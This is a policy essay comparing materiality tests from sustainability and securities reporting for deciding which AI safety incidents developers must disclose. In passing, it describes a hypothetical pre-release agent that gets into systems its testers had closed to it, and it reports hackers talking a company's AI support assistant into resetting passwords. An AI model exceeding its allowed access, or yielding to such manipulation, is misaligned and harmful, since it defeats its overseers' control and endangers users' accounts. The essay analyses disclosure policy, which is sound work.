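# Using Materiality from Sustainability Reporting to Decide Which AI Safety Incidents a Developer Must Disclose

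## Materiality in corporate reports and incidents in AI development

Information is material if it is important enough that a report must include it. The concept comes from accounting, and standard setters have extended it to sustainability reporting, in which companies publish their effects on people, the economy and the environment. A company preparing such a report first does a materiality analysis, in which it lists these effects and works out which ones matter most, and then reports on those.

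Some incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI) are serious and many are trivial, so somebody has to decide which ones a developer must make public. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a study of how governments might collect reports of AI harms, lists a $25.6 million fraud that criminals committed with the help of AI, explicit deepfakes, and a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Materiality analysis is a candidate method for choosing which incidents to disclose because companies already use it to decide what to disclose about pollution, workplace accidents and corruption.

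### Why reports need a filter

A large company affects the world in more ways than any reader could follow, including through its taxes, water use, employment and supply chain. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which writes standards for sustainability reports, therefore has companies prioritize the topics that represent their "most significant impacts". Its foundation standard calls these the material topics (GRI, 2021). Without this filter, a company could bury a death among minor details and still say that it had reported everything. For the same reason, Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, advises companies in its brief *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) to make sure "non-material information does not obscure material information".

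A company that freely chooses what to report can also leave the bad news out altogether. In its companion standard on material topics, GRI (2021) makes the significance of an impact the only criterion for reporting on it. A company may not drop a topic because the data are hard to gather or because it has no plan yet to deal with the problem. It may not offset bad effects with good ones, and should rank the two separately. If GRI lists a topic as likely to be material for its industry and the company decides it is not, the company has to name the topic and explain why. Much of this is guidance, but the duty to explain binds any company that claims to report in accordance with the standards. GRI also has a general principle of balance, which the accountants' body AICPA & CIMA summarises as a fair representation of negative and positive impacts. However, GRI still lets each company decide how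 far down its ranking to report.

Partnership on AI reviewed the formal reports of 25 large technology companies and 25 large companies from other industries, as they stood at the end of July 2025. Of these companies, 64% set out a commitment to responsible AI, while 30% covered the adverse environmental impacts of developing and deploying it. Only 10% described any concerns raised by stakeholders, the people and groups whose interests a company affects or could affect. Among the technology companies, the first two figures were higher (88% and 48%), but the gap between them was somewhat wider. The review recorded only whether a company mentioned a topic, not how well it covered it. A company may also have left out a topic because it did not matter for that company, so the gap does not prove concealment. But one would expect such a gap if companies, free to choose what they report about AI,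 found commitments easier to publish than damage.

### The standard setters

According to GRI's history of its first 25 years, public outcry over the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill led two American non-profits, CERES and the Tellus Institute, to start work on a mechanism for holding companies to account. They founded GRI in Boston in 1997. According to GRI's *Our vision and mission*, the first guidelines followed in 2000 and the present system of standards in 2016. By then the subject had widened from the environment to social and economic matters, and the unit of reporting had become the topic, such as "water and effluents", reviewed once in each reporting period. A single spill is an event within a topic, so applying the procedure to single AI incidents means using it on a smaller unit than GRI designed it for.

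The International Integrated Reporting Council (IIRC), formed in August 2010, approached reporting from the investor's side. IAS Plus, an accounting news site, describes the council's aim as a report that would combine financial and non-financial measures and show how an organisation creates value over time. Its 2013 framework was meant to improve the information available to "providers of financial capital", in the words of FM Magazine's *IIRC releases International Integrated Reporting Framework* (2013). In June 2021 the IIRC merged with the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), an American body that wrote industry-specific standards, to form the Value Reporting Foundation, as IAS Plus' *IFRS Foundation and Value Reporting Foundation complete consolidation* (2022) records. The IFRS Foundation (2022), whose accounting standards more than 140 jurisdictions require, announced on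 1 August 2022 that it had finished absorbing the Value Reporting Foundation.

The IFRS Foundation consolidated the VRF and CDSB to support its new International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which it had launched in November 2021. According to Accounting Today's *IFRS Foundation forms International Sustainability Standards Board, consolidates VRF and CDSB*, financial regulators and investors had demanded the mergers, so the ISSB writes for investors.

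An EU directive requires certain companies to disclose their sustainability impacts, risks and opportunities publicly under the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), which the European Commission simplified in its *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026). The revised text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 21 September 2026, as noted in Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS*. It has fewer mandatory data points but keeps double materiality, according to EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting*. Under double materiality, a company reports a matter if it is important to investors or if the company's effect on the world is significant enough. The duty now falls only on companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million, a change that ACTMedia's *Fewer Companies Must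 Report Under CSRD, but ESG Data Isn’t Going Away* (2026) attributes to a directive of February 2026. This size threshold would be an awkward starting point for AI incident disclosure, because a small developer can have a widely used model.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The definitions that come closest to a common reference are those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, draw the main line at harm. An AI incident is an event, or a series of them, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm may take any of four forms:

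- injury to people or damage to their health, mental health included;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or breach of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have led to harm but did not.

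AI incidents cover a wide range of events, including both intentional and unintentional misuse. A developer can cause an incident before releasing anything, for instance by training a model on proprietary material in breach of copyright. Financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation also count, as harms to property.

Because the OECD's definition of an incident is so broad, Perset and Aranda grade incidents by severity. A serious incident involves death, serious harm to health, or comparably serious damage of the other kinds, and a disaster is a serious incident that may exceed a community's capacity to cope. They also allow for small incidents that add up to a serious one. They write that the serious class should include "substantial, material incidents", but they give no test for "material" and leave each jurisdiction free to define seriousness in its own way. A disclosure rule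 built on these grades would still need to specify what makes an incident serious enough, and a materiality test is one way to do that.

The OECD has kept the wording of both definitions. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats them as the basis for a reporting form with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, which countries can use for compulsory or voluntary schemes. Others define the terms differently. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Under their own working definition, an incident is either a near miss or a harm event, which may follow when a flaw in a system (their "hazard") meets the outside world (a "situation").

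A law requiring developers to disclose "all serious incidents" would cover a narrowly avoided catastrophe under Wei and Heim's definition but not under the OECD's. The OECD's definition is more useful for deciding what to disclose because it separates actual harm from potential harm, and the two may call for different treatment.

### Public disclosure and confidential reports

A developer can disclose an incident publicly, for anyone to read, or report it confidentially to a public authority that does not publish the report. (Wei and Heim use "confidential" differently, for a system that protects the identity of the person reporting.) Sustainability reporting leads to public disclosure; GRI's stated purpose is to let companies "publicly disclose" their main impacts and so become more accountable for them. China and the EU were the only jurisdictions Wei and Heim found that had adopted reporting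 mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025, and both require companies to report to government.

The two channels serve different purposes. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and distinguished between systems for learning from past failures and systems for holding companies to account. Few systems do both. If people expect a voluntary report to lead to a fine, they stop reporting, and the authority learns nothing. Publicity could plausibly have the same effect, because a developer that expects the press to cover every report has a reason not to look too hard for incidents.

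A threshold that works for reports to an authority may be wrong for published reports. An authority can take in hundreds of minor reports and notice that five developers have had the same failure, which argues for a low threshold. Published reports compete for readers' attention, and they may expose a victim's private life or show others how to repeat an attack. These are reasons for a higher threshold, but they do not hold in every case. The public may benefit greatly from learning about a modest fault that users could then avoid, even if it is of little interest to a regulator. A company can also avoid some of the conflict by publishing that an incident happened and withholding the details. GRI similarly lets a company omit certain confidential information if it says what it left out and why.

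Outsiders currently rely heavily on the press to learn about AI incidents. The OECD runs a public monitor that uses language models to sort news coverage into incidents and hazards. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor probably captures only a subset of what happens. An event inside a developer's own test environment will not appear there unless someone discloses it.

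### Three events to sort

In February 2023, Google's new chatbot, Bard, made a factual error, and the company's shares fell nine percent in a day, a loss of about $100 billion in market value. *AI-Related Risk* (2023), a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, uses the case as its leading example. The error injured nobody, but the OECD counts financial loss as harm to property, so one could argue that the fall in the share price turned a trivial error into an incident. Most wrong chatbot answers don't affect a share price or harm anyone, and a developer that published each of them would make its other disclosures hard to find.

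Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to suggest drug doses, the system suggests ten times the right amount, and a patient suffers permanent kidney damage. Under the OECD's definitions, this is an incident and very probably a serious one. The patient may never have heard of the developer. A settlement could be too small to notice in a large company's accounts, and the developer's investors may never learn of the injury.

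The third event, also hypothetical, happens before release. A developer is testing an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer on its own, and the agent gains access to systems that the testers had closed to it. Staff notice within the hour and shut it down. Nothing is damaged or stolen. The OECD would class this as a hazard, while Wei and Heim would class it as an incident. If the same agent was due to go to millions of users the following week, this might be the most important of the three events. It is also the one that outsiders are least likely to discover. A full public account could reveal the method to others, but giving that account to an authority would not carry the same risk, so the choice of who receives a disclosure matters here as much as the threshold for requiring one.

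### The first proposals to report AI risk this way

The people who developed the idea of governing AI through sustainability reporting were concerned mainly with the value of companies. Mardi Witzel and Niraj Bhargava could point to only a few predecessors in their August 2023 paper for CIGI. Henrik Skaug Sætra had proposed in 2021 to evaluate a company's AI against the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and James Brusseau had found the usual environmental, social and governance ratings of companies inadequate for judging AI.

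Witzel and Bhargava, who both worked with a firm that sells AI governance services, addressed their proposals to the ISSB and worked from the March 2022 draft of its general standard. They began by citing an estimate that intangible assets grew from 17% of the market value of the S&P 500 in 1975 to 84% in 2015. They argued that AI is an intangible asset whose risks do not show up in conventional accounts but eventually turn into costs, so investors should read about them beforehand. They found that the SASB standard for software companies had metrics for data breaches and government requests for user data but nothing specific to AI. They suggested new AI topics for all industries and perhaps a separate set for AI developers.

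They deliberately considered only what is material to a company's finances. They thought the mere presence of AI in a business would probably not qualify, and that information about AI risk would more likely become material above "some threshold". They wanted companies to disclose policies for the whole enterprise, policies for particular uses, and measures of performance on both. A log of incidents is not on that list, although a few of their sample questions come close, such as whether a developer has ever broken AI regulations. They also saw nothing in the AI of 2023 that should allow it to escape human control, and none of their examples resembles an agent that gets into forbidden systems during a test.

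Partnership on AI took up the project two years later and broadened it to cover effects on people and society as well as on investors. In its view, the existing standards deal mainly with older subjects such as climate change and labour conditions in supply chains. It proposes first giving companies a common method for identifying and ranking their AI-related impacts, then basing disclosure recommendations on that method. Its review of the fifty companies also found a gap directly relevant to incidents. Some developers publish model cards or system cards, which describe a particular model and its risks. The companies' formal reports sometimes mention these documents but do not include their findings, and Partnership on AI leaves open whether they should.

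## Choosing whose interests make an incident material

The proposals of Witzel and Bhargava and of Partnership on AI would lead developers to disclose different incidents, because an event is material only to a particular audience and for a particular purpose. The Corporate Reporting Dialogue's *Statement of Common Principles of Materiality* (2016), a joint text by reporting bodies that included GRI and the IIRC, gives the example of an executive who occasionally falsifies expense claims. The sums are too small to matter in the financial accounts, but they may matter a great deal in a report on the company's business ethics. The Dialogue agreed that material information is "reasonably capable of making a difference to the conclusions reasonable stakeholders may draw", and left each body to adapt this principle to its own mission.

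Anyone who writes a disclosure rule for AI incidents first has to decide whose interests count. This choice matters in a hypothetical incident where a developer's chatbot gives wrong advice about medicine doses, harming 300 people, 12 of whom need hospital care. The developer expects to pay $6 million in liability, which is 0.03% of its $20 billion annual revenue.

| Test | A matter is material if... | Must the developer disclose the incident? |
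|---|---|---|
| Investor test | it would probably matter to a reasonable investor | Probably not |
| IIRC, 2013 | it could substantively affect the company's ability to create value | Probably not |
| GRI, 2016 | it reflects a significant impact, or substantively influences stakeholders | Yes, on the wording |
| GRI, 2021 | it is among the company's most significant impacts | Very probably |
| Double materiality (ESRS, 2026) | it passes the investor test or the impact test | Very probably, because of the impact test |

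### The reasonable investor

The classic wording of the investor test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries owned 34% of TSC Industries and wanted to buy all of its assets. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement left out facts about National's control over TSC and about how favourable the terms were.

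A lower court had counted as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court found this standard too low and held that an omitted fact is material only if a reasonable shareholder would, in all likelihood, "consider it important in deciding how to vote". The fact need not be enough to change the vote, but a reasonable investor must be likely to see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The justices feared that under a lower standard, managers worried about lawsuits would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

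The phrase "total mix" makes the importance of a fact depend on what investors already know. The joint statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, but it disclosed the 34% stake and that five of TSC's ten directors were National's nominees. The Court therefore declined to treat the chairmanship as so obviously important that a judge could settle the point without a trial. By the same reasoning, a developer that already warns investors about harmful medical advice could argue that one more case adds little.

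The ISSB's general standard, IFRS S1 (2023), applies an investor test to sustainability information. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions that investors, lenders and other creditors make based on a company's financial reports. This test and the Court's both concern the same kind of reader, someone deciding whether to put money into the company or keep it there, although "could" sounds weaker than the Court's "would".

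The dosing incident probably isn't material under either version. An investor in a company with $20 billion in revenue has little reason to change a decision over a $6 million liability. If the developer's revenue were $60 million, the same liability would equal 10% of it, and the incident would very likely be material even though the injuries were identical. Even then, the rule in *TSC* would not by itself require the developer to announce the incident, since it only prohibits omissions that make a company's statement false or misleading.

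But the 0.03% figure alone does not settle whether the incident is material to investors. In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug manufacturer wanted the Supreme Court to treat reports of harm from a product as immaterial unless they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Court refused to adopt that rule and applied the "total mix" standard again. The product, a cold remedy, brought in about 70% of the manufacturer's sales, so even a few reports could threaten the business. Similarly, if the 12 hospital cases made it likely that regulators would ban the chatbot from answering medical questions, and those answers brought in a large share of the developer's revenue, the incident could be material to investors, but only because of the threat to revenue.

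The best argument for the investor test is that it is comparatively definite, because it concerns one kind of reader with a fairly clear purpose and courts have applied it for decades. American shareholders can also enforce it themselves by suing. The Court wanted doubts about an omission resolved in shareholders' favour, partly because management controls what goes into the statement. That reasoning suits AI incidents well, since the developer may be the only party that knows what happened.

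### The IIRC's test of value creation

Under the IIRC's 2013 framework, a matter is material if it could substantively affect an organisation's ability to create value in the short, medium or long term. The framework defines value broadly and lists six "capitals" that a company draws on, including employees' skills, relationships with outside groups and natural resources. Companies are also supposed to describe how they respond to their stakeholders' needs.

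The IIRC wrote its test mainly for providers of financial capital, though the test can look like one for all stakeholders. The IIRC did not expect a report to meet every stakeholder's need for information. In its framework, a company's effects on other people belong in the report when they affect the company's ability to create value for itself.

The developer would therefore have to work out whether the 300 injuries are likely to harm its own business. The expected $6 million gives little reason to think they will. But if hospitals began to cancel contracts, or users stopped trusting the chatbot with serious questions, the incident could become material long before any loss appeared in the accounts. The case for the IIRC's test rests on such slow effects, and an AI developer depends heavily on trust. Yet an injury that nobody traces to the chatbot doesn't damage trust. Under this test, as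 under the investor test, an incident can be immaterial because the public doesn't know about it.

### GRI's two-part rule and how companies misapplied it

Under GRI's 2016 definition, restated in its answers to frequently asked questions (GRI, 2021), a topic was material if it reflected the organisation's "significant economic, environmental, and social impacts", or if it had a substantive influence on "the assessments and decisions of stakeholders", or both. People commonly describe GRI materiality as a matter of what stakeholders care about, which covers only the second part of that definition. In *G4 Revamps Materiality While Staying True to Its Roots*, Sustainable Brands reported that G4, the version of GRI's guidelines that preceded the 2016 standards, already joined the same two parts with an "or" and had kept the core definition essentially unchanged.

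The dosing incident put 12 people in hospital, which is almost certainly a significant social impact. Since a significant impact was enough on its own, the developer would have had to report on the incident whatever its stakeholders thought.

Many companies got this wrong when they used the materiality matrix, a chart in the 2016 standards that plotted the significance of impacts against influence on stakeholders. GRI says the approach often led to bias for two reasons. Companies ranked an impact highly only if the stakeholders they consulted raised it, so the ranking depended on whom they asked. They also tended to judge an impact's significance by what it meant for themselves, so they reported effects on the company instead of its effects on the world.

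Both errors could affect the dosing incident. Suppose the developer consults its largest business customers, its staff and a trade association. They raise data privacy and electricity use, and nobody thinks of medical advice, so the incident scores low for influence on stakeholders. Managers then rate its significance by the $6 million it will cost, and it scores low on that axis of the chart too. The developer therefore leaves the incident out of the report, although the definition plainly covered it.

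### What GRI changed in 2021

In the revised standards, material topics are those that represent an organisation's most significant impacts on the economy, the environment and people, including impacts on their human rights. The significance of the impact is now the "sole criterion", in GRI's words, so influence on stakeholders no longer makes a topic material by itself. GRI dropped the matrix because only one criterion remained. It also ruled out the second error by stating that a company may not give a material topic lower priority because it considers the topic financially immaterial. The new rules took effect for reports published from 1 January 2023.

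GRI still expects companies to consult stakeholders, but as sources of evidence about what impacts the company has and how significant they are. For the dosing incident, the developer would contact injured users, or pharmacists who had seen them, to learn how ill they became and whether they recovered. The developer would use their answers to assess the harm, but whether they wanted to read about the incident in a report would not determine whether it was material.

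GRI narrowed the definition of a stakeholder at the same time. The old definition also included anyone whose actions could be expected to affect the company's ability to carry out its strategy. The new one covers only individuals and groups with interests that the company's activities affect or could affect. Being able to embarrass the developer no longer makes a newspaper a stakeholder, but a user who took the wrong dose is one even if she has no influence.

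During the 2020 consultation, the business news site TriplePundit pointed out that the new definition would influence how companies manage their impacts as well as what they report. GRI (2021) summarised the 144 submissions it received. "Many" respondents, its label for 30% to 50%, supported the new definition. "A few", meaning fewer than 10%, wanted to keep the old one and worried that companies would engage less with stakeholders and choose topics that suited their own interests. Another small group wanted GRI to adopt double materiality. GRI's standards board kept its proposal but gave stakeholder engagement more prominence. Support among people who chose to respond is weak evidence that the new rule works better. In the published feedback, British consultant Alexandra McKay welcomed the change because a company could skew the old assessment by choosing a narrow set of outside stakeholders.

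Under the 2021 definition, the dosing incident is very probably material. The harm has already happened, so only its severity counts. That depends on how grave the harm is, how widespread it is and how hard it is to put right, and any one of these can make an impact severe. But because the definition includes the word "most", a developer could still exclude the incident. GRI tells companies to assess each impact in relation to their other impacts and to choose their own cut-off, so a developer whose products had done much worse damage that year could place these 300 injuries below it. Companies also report by topic under GRI, so the developer might cover GRI's existing topic of "customer health and safety" without describing this incident.

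The best argument for the impact test is that its answer does not depend on the company's revenue, whether the victims sue, or whether the press is interested. GRI also argues to investors that "most, if not all" impacts will eventually become financially material. If this were true of all impacts, the investor test would catch the same incidents as the impact test, only later. GRI seems to have become more cautious about the claim. GRI's *Item 05* (2021), a staff draft from February of that year, makes it without the words "most, if not all". The dosing incident could well be an exception, because once the developer has paid the $6 million, investors may have nothing left to worry about, while some of the 12 people who went to hospital may still be ill.

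### Concern as a way of finding harm

The critics of GRI's change had a point, because outsiders often notice harm before the company does. A developer can see that its chatbot recommended a dose, but usually can't see whether the user took it or what happened next. A poison-control centre that gets a dozen similar calls in a week might work out the connection first. Under the 2016 definition, the centre's alarm could make the topic material if it influenced stakeholders' assessments or decisions, even if the developer doubted that the chatbot was to blame. Under the 2021 definition, the developer should take the alarm seriously as evidence, but it makes the final judgement about how severe the harm was.

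However, concern is not a reliable measure of harm. As GRI noted in the same draft, people may not know that they are a company's stakeholders, especially if its activities have not affected them yet. In the dosing incident, even people who have fallen ill may blame the medicine or their own mistake. Public concern can also be intense when nobody has been injured, as with Bard's factual error. A pure stakeholder test could therefore require the developer to disclose an embarrassing mistake but not the hospital cases.

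A disclosure rule could still require the developer to investigate any credible complaint from outside, and to record its reasons if it decides that the incident is not material. The severity of the incident, rather than the level of concern, would then determine whether the developer had to publish it. Requiring recorded reasons would go further than GRI, whose guidance only recommends that companies document their decisions and subjective judgements.

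### Double materiality after the European revision

The ESRS use double materiality, which combines the investor test with the impact test, and passing either one is enough. EFRAG, the association that advises the European Commission on reporting standards, publishes the current text as *2026 Revised ESRS* (2026). Double materiality differs from GRI's 2016 rule, which also had two parts but paired a company's impacts with the views of stakeholders rather than the interests of investors and lenders.

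The ESRS define severity much as GRI does, so the dosing incident very probably passes the impact test. It probably fails the financial test, which weighs both the likelihood and the potential size of a financial effect.

Under the revised standards, a company assesses an actual harm as it occurred, so successful containment lowers the severity, but repairs made in the same reporting period do not. In EFRAG's example of an oil spill, containing the spill counts as mitigation, while repairing the damage counts as remediation. If the developer blocked the faulty advice within an hour and kept the number of injured people to 300 instead of 3,000, it could use the lower figure, but it could not call the incident less severe because it had paid for the victims' treatment.

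Once a topic qualifies, the company decides which information about it to publish. Information is material if leaving it out could reasonably affect the decisions of investors or other readers, including business partners, trade unions and civil society organisations. Stakeholders' views therefore matter again at this stage. The developer has to report on the safety of its users if the impact is severe enough, but it has to describe the dosing incident only if the information would be useful to readers. It probably would be, since a patients' organisation could use it to decide whether to warn its members about the chatbot.

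The European Commission made this filter stricter than EFRAG had proposed. Under EFRAG's draft, companies were "not required to" disclose immaterial information, whereas under the final text they "shall not" disclose it, with a few exceptions. The Commission also emphasised that a company may take a "top-down" approach, judging a whole topic from its strategy, sector and business model, generally without assessing each impact separately. This saves work but is risky for incidents, because a developer could conclude from its business model that harm to users is not a material topic and never examine the dosing cases. The standards do require a specific assessment if the general analysis doesn't make the answer evident, and a developer whose chatbot gives medical advice would struggle to argue that the topic is evidently immaterial.

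Companies covered by the ESRS must apply the revised text to financial years from 2027 and may apply it to 2026. An American developer could come under separate rules for companies based outside the EU. Since the changes of February 2026, these rules cover only groups with more than €450 million of EU turnover and a subsidiary or branch with more than €200 million, according to INC's *EU* (2026), a notice from the nut and dried fruit industry's trade body. EFRAG's *ESRS-40a Exposure Draft* (2026), published in July, contains draft standards for these companies, including one on consumers and end-users.

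Double materiality is the broadest of these tests. It can cover both Bard's error, which injured nobody, and the dosing incident, which cost shareholders very little. A few respondents wanted GRI to adopt it because they thought it would give a more complete picture of a company, but it requires a second assessment and a longer report. For a rule about AI safety incidents, the financial test may add little, because the extra incidents it would bring in matter to investors but do little harm to anyone else. A regulator could reasonably leave those to securities law and base the duty to publish safety incidents on the impact test alone.

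## What the investor test leaves out

The United States relies heavily on securities law to expose harms, even those to the public. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe in public filings any risks, including those from AI, that are material under the reasonable-investor test. To measure how much this test captures, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked whether companies involved in AI incidents had ever warned investors about that kind of harm. In half of the cases they could check, the companies had not.

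### Matching incidents to filings

The researchers took 9,001 incidents from three public databases, including the OECD's monitor, covering January 2016 to September 2026. For each incident, they identified who provided or deployed the system and assigned the harm to one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. They then collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies and searched them for risk passages naming the same types.

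Language models did the coding. The main model's codes closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, but it may have miscoded some of the rest.

To compare what a company said before an incident with what it said afterwards, the researchers needed filings from both sides of the event. Only 1,901 incidents qualified, mainly because 6,771 of the 9,001 involved no company that files with the SEC. They sorted these into four groups:

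| Outcome | When did the company name this kind of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Before the incident and in the next filing | 845 | 44.5% |
| Eventually disclosed | Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Dropped | Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Missed | Neither before nor afterwards | 950 | 50.0% |

Two incidents from November 2024, both involving Google's parent company Alphabet, show the difference. In the first, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet warned investors about that type of risk in its filings before and after the incident, so the incident counts as covered. In the second, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their income and press freedom. Alphabet named no such risk in either filing, so the incident counts as missed.

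### Harms to society at large

Companies named the relevant risk type for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system malfunctioned, gave false information or had a security weakness. They named it for 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable news and the concentration of power. The share of missed incidents also rose with the breadth of the harm, from 41% where the incident harmed individuals or organisations to 53% where it harmed groups and 78% where it harmed society.

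The gap also appears within single companies, so differences in the length of their filings do not fully explain it. Alphabet had named the risk type beforehand for 66% of its own system failures and none of its harms to society, and Microsoft's figures were 60% and zero. The size of the gap depends on how narrowly the risks are categorized. When the researchers used seven broad categories instead of 24 narrow ones, the share of harms to society whose risk type had not been named fell from 98% to 58%, while the share for system failures stayed at 33%. They prefer the narrow categories because under the broad ones, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as a warning about damage to the news media. That is a good reason, but the direction of the result is still more certain than the finding that companies had named the risk type for only 2% of harms to society.

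The overall missed share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026 because the number of disclosed incidents grew, from about 20 per quarter in 2021 to about 70. The number of missed incidents stayed between about 25 and 35 per quarter. Companies also didn't seem to be learning from their own accidents. Most began warning about AI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and only 6% of first-time warnings followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year. Even with these new warnings, companies have missed 96% of harms to society since the start of 2024, compared with 99% before.

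### Warnings without incidents

Even a covered incident may never appear in a filing. In January 2026, Meta told investors that its AI tools exposed it to new vulnerabilities. In April, hackers talked Meta's AI support assistant into resetting passwords and took over Instagram accounts, including the former Obama White House account. Allmendinger and colleagues count this incident as covered, but when Meta next revised its warning to investors, it added nothing about that type of risk.

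After 88% of covered incidents, the company either left its warning unchanged or revised it without adding anything relevant. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Many warnings were also very general. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as covering an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up. The 49.7% of incidents that count as disclosed is therefore an upper limit on what investors could have learned, and for anyone who wants to know what happened to the victims, the figure is much closer to 1.7%.

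The law gives companies some reason to be vague. According to the study's legal appendix, shareholders cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, although the SEC can still act against one. But describing a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred can mislead investors, and Facebook paid $100 million to settle an SEC case of this kind over the misuse of user data. Failing to disclose an incident is therefore not evidence that a company broke the law, and the researchers don't claim that it is.

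### Do harms to others become costs to the company?

Defenders of the investor test can reply that harm to others eventually costs the company money through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. GRI makes much the same argument to investors. David Freiberg, Jean Rogers and George Serafeim set out the defenders' argument in a 2020 Harvard Business School working paper, and Allmendinger and colleagues treat it as a prediction to test.

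The prediction seems to hold where victims can identify themselves and sue. Meta agreed to pay $650 million to settle a privacy case in Illinois, and shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved the settlement. Companies disclosed privacy and discrimination risks far more often than harms to society, though for fewer than half of the incidents. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control, so these companies may soon face such costs for a newer kind of harm.

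Contrary to the prediction, companies that had not named a risk before an incident named it in their next filing only 9% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the next filing may be a quarterly report due within weeks, while a lawsuit can take years. The long-term figures are stronger evidence. From 2016 to September 2026, no more than 2% of the companies ever had a warning in force about damage to the information ecosystem, about disinformation and surveillance, or about the concentration of power. If such harms regularly led to large costs, more companies would probably have noticed within a decade.

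The companies may also have borne costs that they didn't disclose. The researchers cannot rule this out, because they saw only the companies' filings. They think it more likely that the companies had little cost to disclose, because a harm spread across the whole public rarely gives any one person a claim.

Fraud does not fit the prediction well, because its victims are identifiable and their losses can be measured in money, yet companies still missed 42% of fraud incidents. In most of these, someone else had misused the company's system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. So however much the victims lose, whether a fraud is material to a platform's investors depends partly on who can sue the platform.

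Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could make such harms material by fining the companies responsible. The EU's AI Act, for instance, allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, which is enough to matter to investors. But an authority has to know about a harm before it can fine anyone for it, and when the developer holds the evidence, the authority may depend on the disclosure that the investor test didn't require.

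### Why a large company can call a serious incident immaterial

Investors judge a loss against the size of the whole company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the AI developer Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. The hypothetical dosing incident has an expected liability of $6 million, which is less than an hour of revenue at that rate. A single incident would have to cost $168 million to reach 1% of that quarter's revenue. A company that judges its incidents one at a time could have dozens like the dosing case without any being material.

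The investor test may leave out incidents at companies like Amazon and Apple. Amazon had a warning about the relevant type of risk in force for 8 of the 150 incidents in which its AI systems injured workers or failed users, and Apple for 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident is too small to matter to investors in a company of that size, especially if AI isn't its main business. Tesla, whose cars depend on driver-assistance software, had warned beforehand in 93% of its cases. But size can't be the whole explanation, since Alphabet is also very large and had warned in 44% of its cases. The researchers didn't test the effect of size separately.

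A disclosure rule for AI incidents that used the investor test would be most lenient towards the largest developers, since an incident must cause them a larger loss before it becomes material. This is a serious problem because the largest developers are likely to have the most users and so can injure the most people.

### Improving the investor route

Some researchers would rather fix securities disclosure than replace it. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues, 2025) starts from Form 8-K, which American public companies use to announce significant events within four business days. Some events, such as bankruptcy, always require a filing. Others require one only if they are material, and since 2023 these have included cybersecurity incidents. The paper proposes that the SEC add a similar item for AI incidents, require a section on AI in the annual report,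 and publish guidance on what is material.

One study covered 7,856 Form 8-K filings that mentioned AI, made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Most were about contracts and financial results, and about two-thirds were positive in tone. They rarely mentioned risks or safeguards. Similarly, Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies used 8-K filings to report just 27 of the 1,901 incidents. A dedicated item on the form would at least give companies an obvious place to report an incident. Unlike a general warning in an annual report, it would also produce a dated account of an actual event.

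The proposal also includes warning signs that should make a company consider filing, such as an unusual rise in harmful outputs or in the rate at which users get past a model's safeguards. An earlier version, the Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025), points out that companies already monitor such figures. The warning signs would be just as useful under an impact test, because they make a company investigate a problem before anyone has complained or sued.

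The test's weakness is its definition of an incident. Strauss and colleagues would require a filing when an AI failure has "a meaningful effect on operations, customers, compliance, or financial results". Their examples are a model that misprices loans, an outage, an error the company has to correct for its customers, and the loss of another company's model that a product depends on. The dosing incident might qualify because the injured people were users of the chatbot, but a large developer could argue that the effect on its business was too small. The Turkish news outlets' losses would probably not count, because the outlets were not Google's customers in the ordinary sense. Nor would the hypothetical agent that got into forbidden systems during a test, unless the company's business suffered. Strauss and colleagues chose this trigger because they want AI oversight to start from effects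 on the business that investors and courts already understand.

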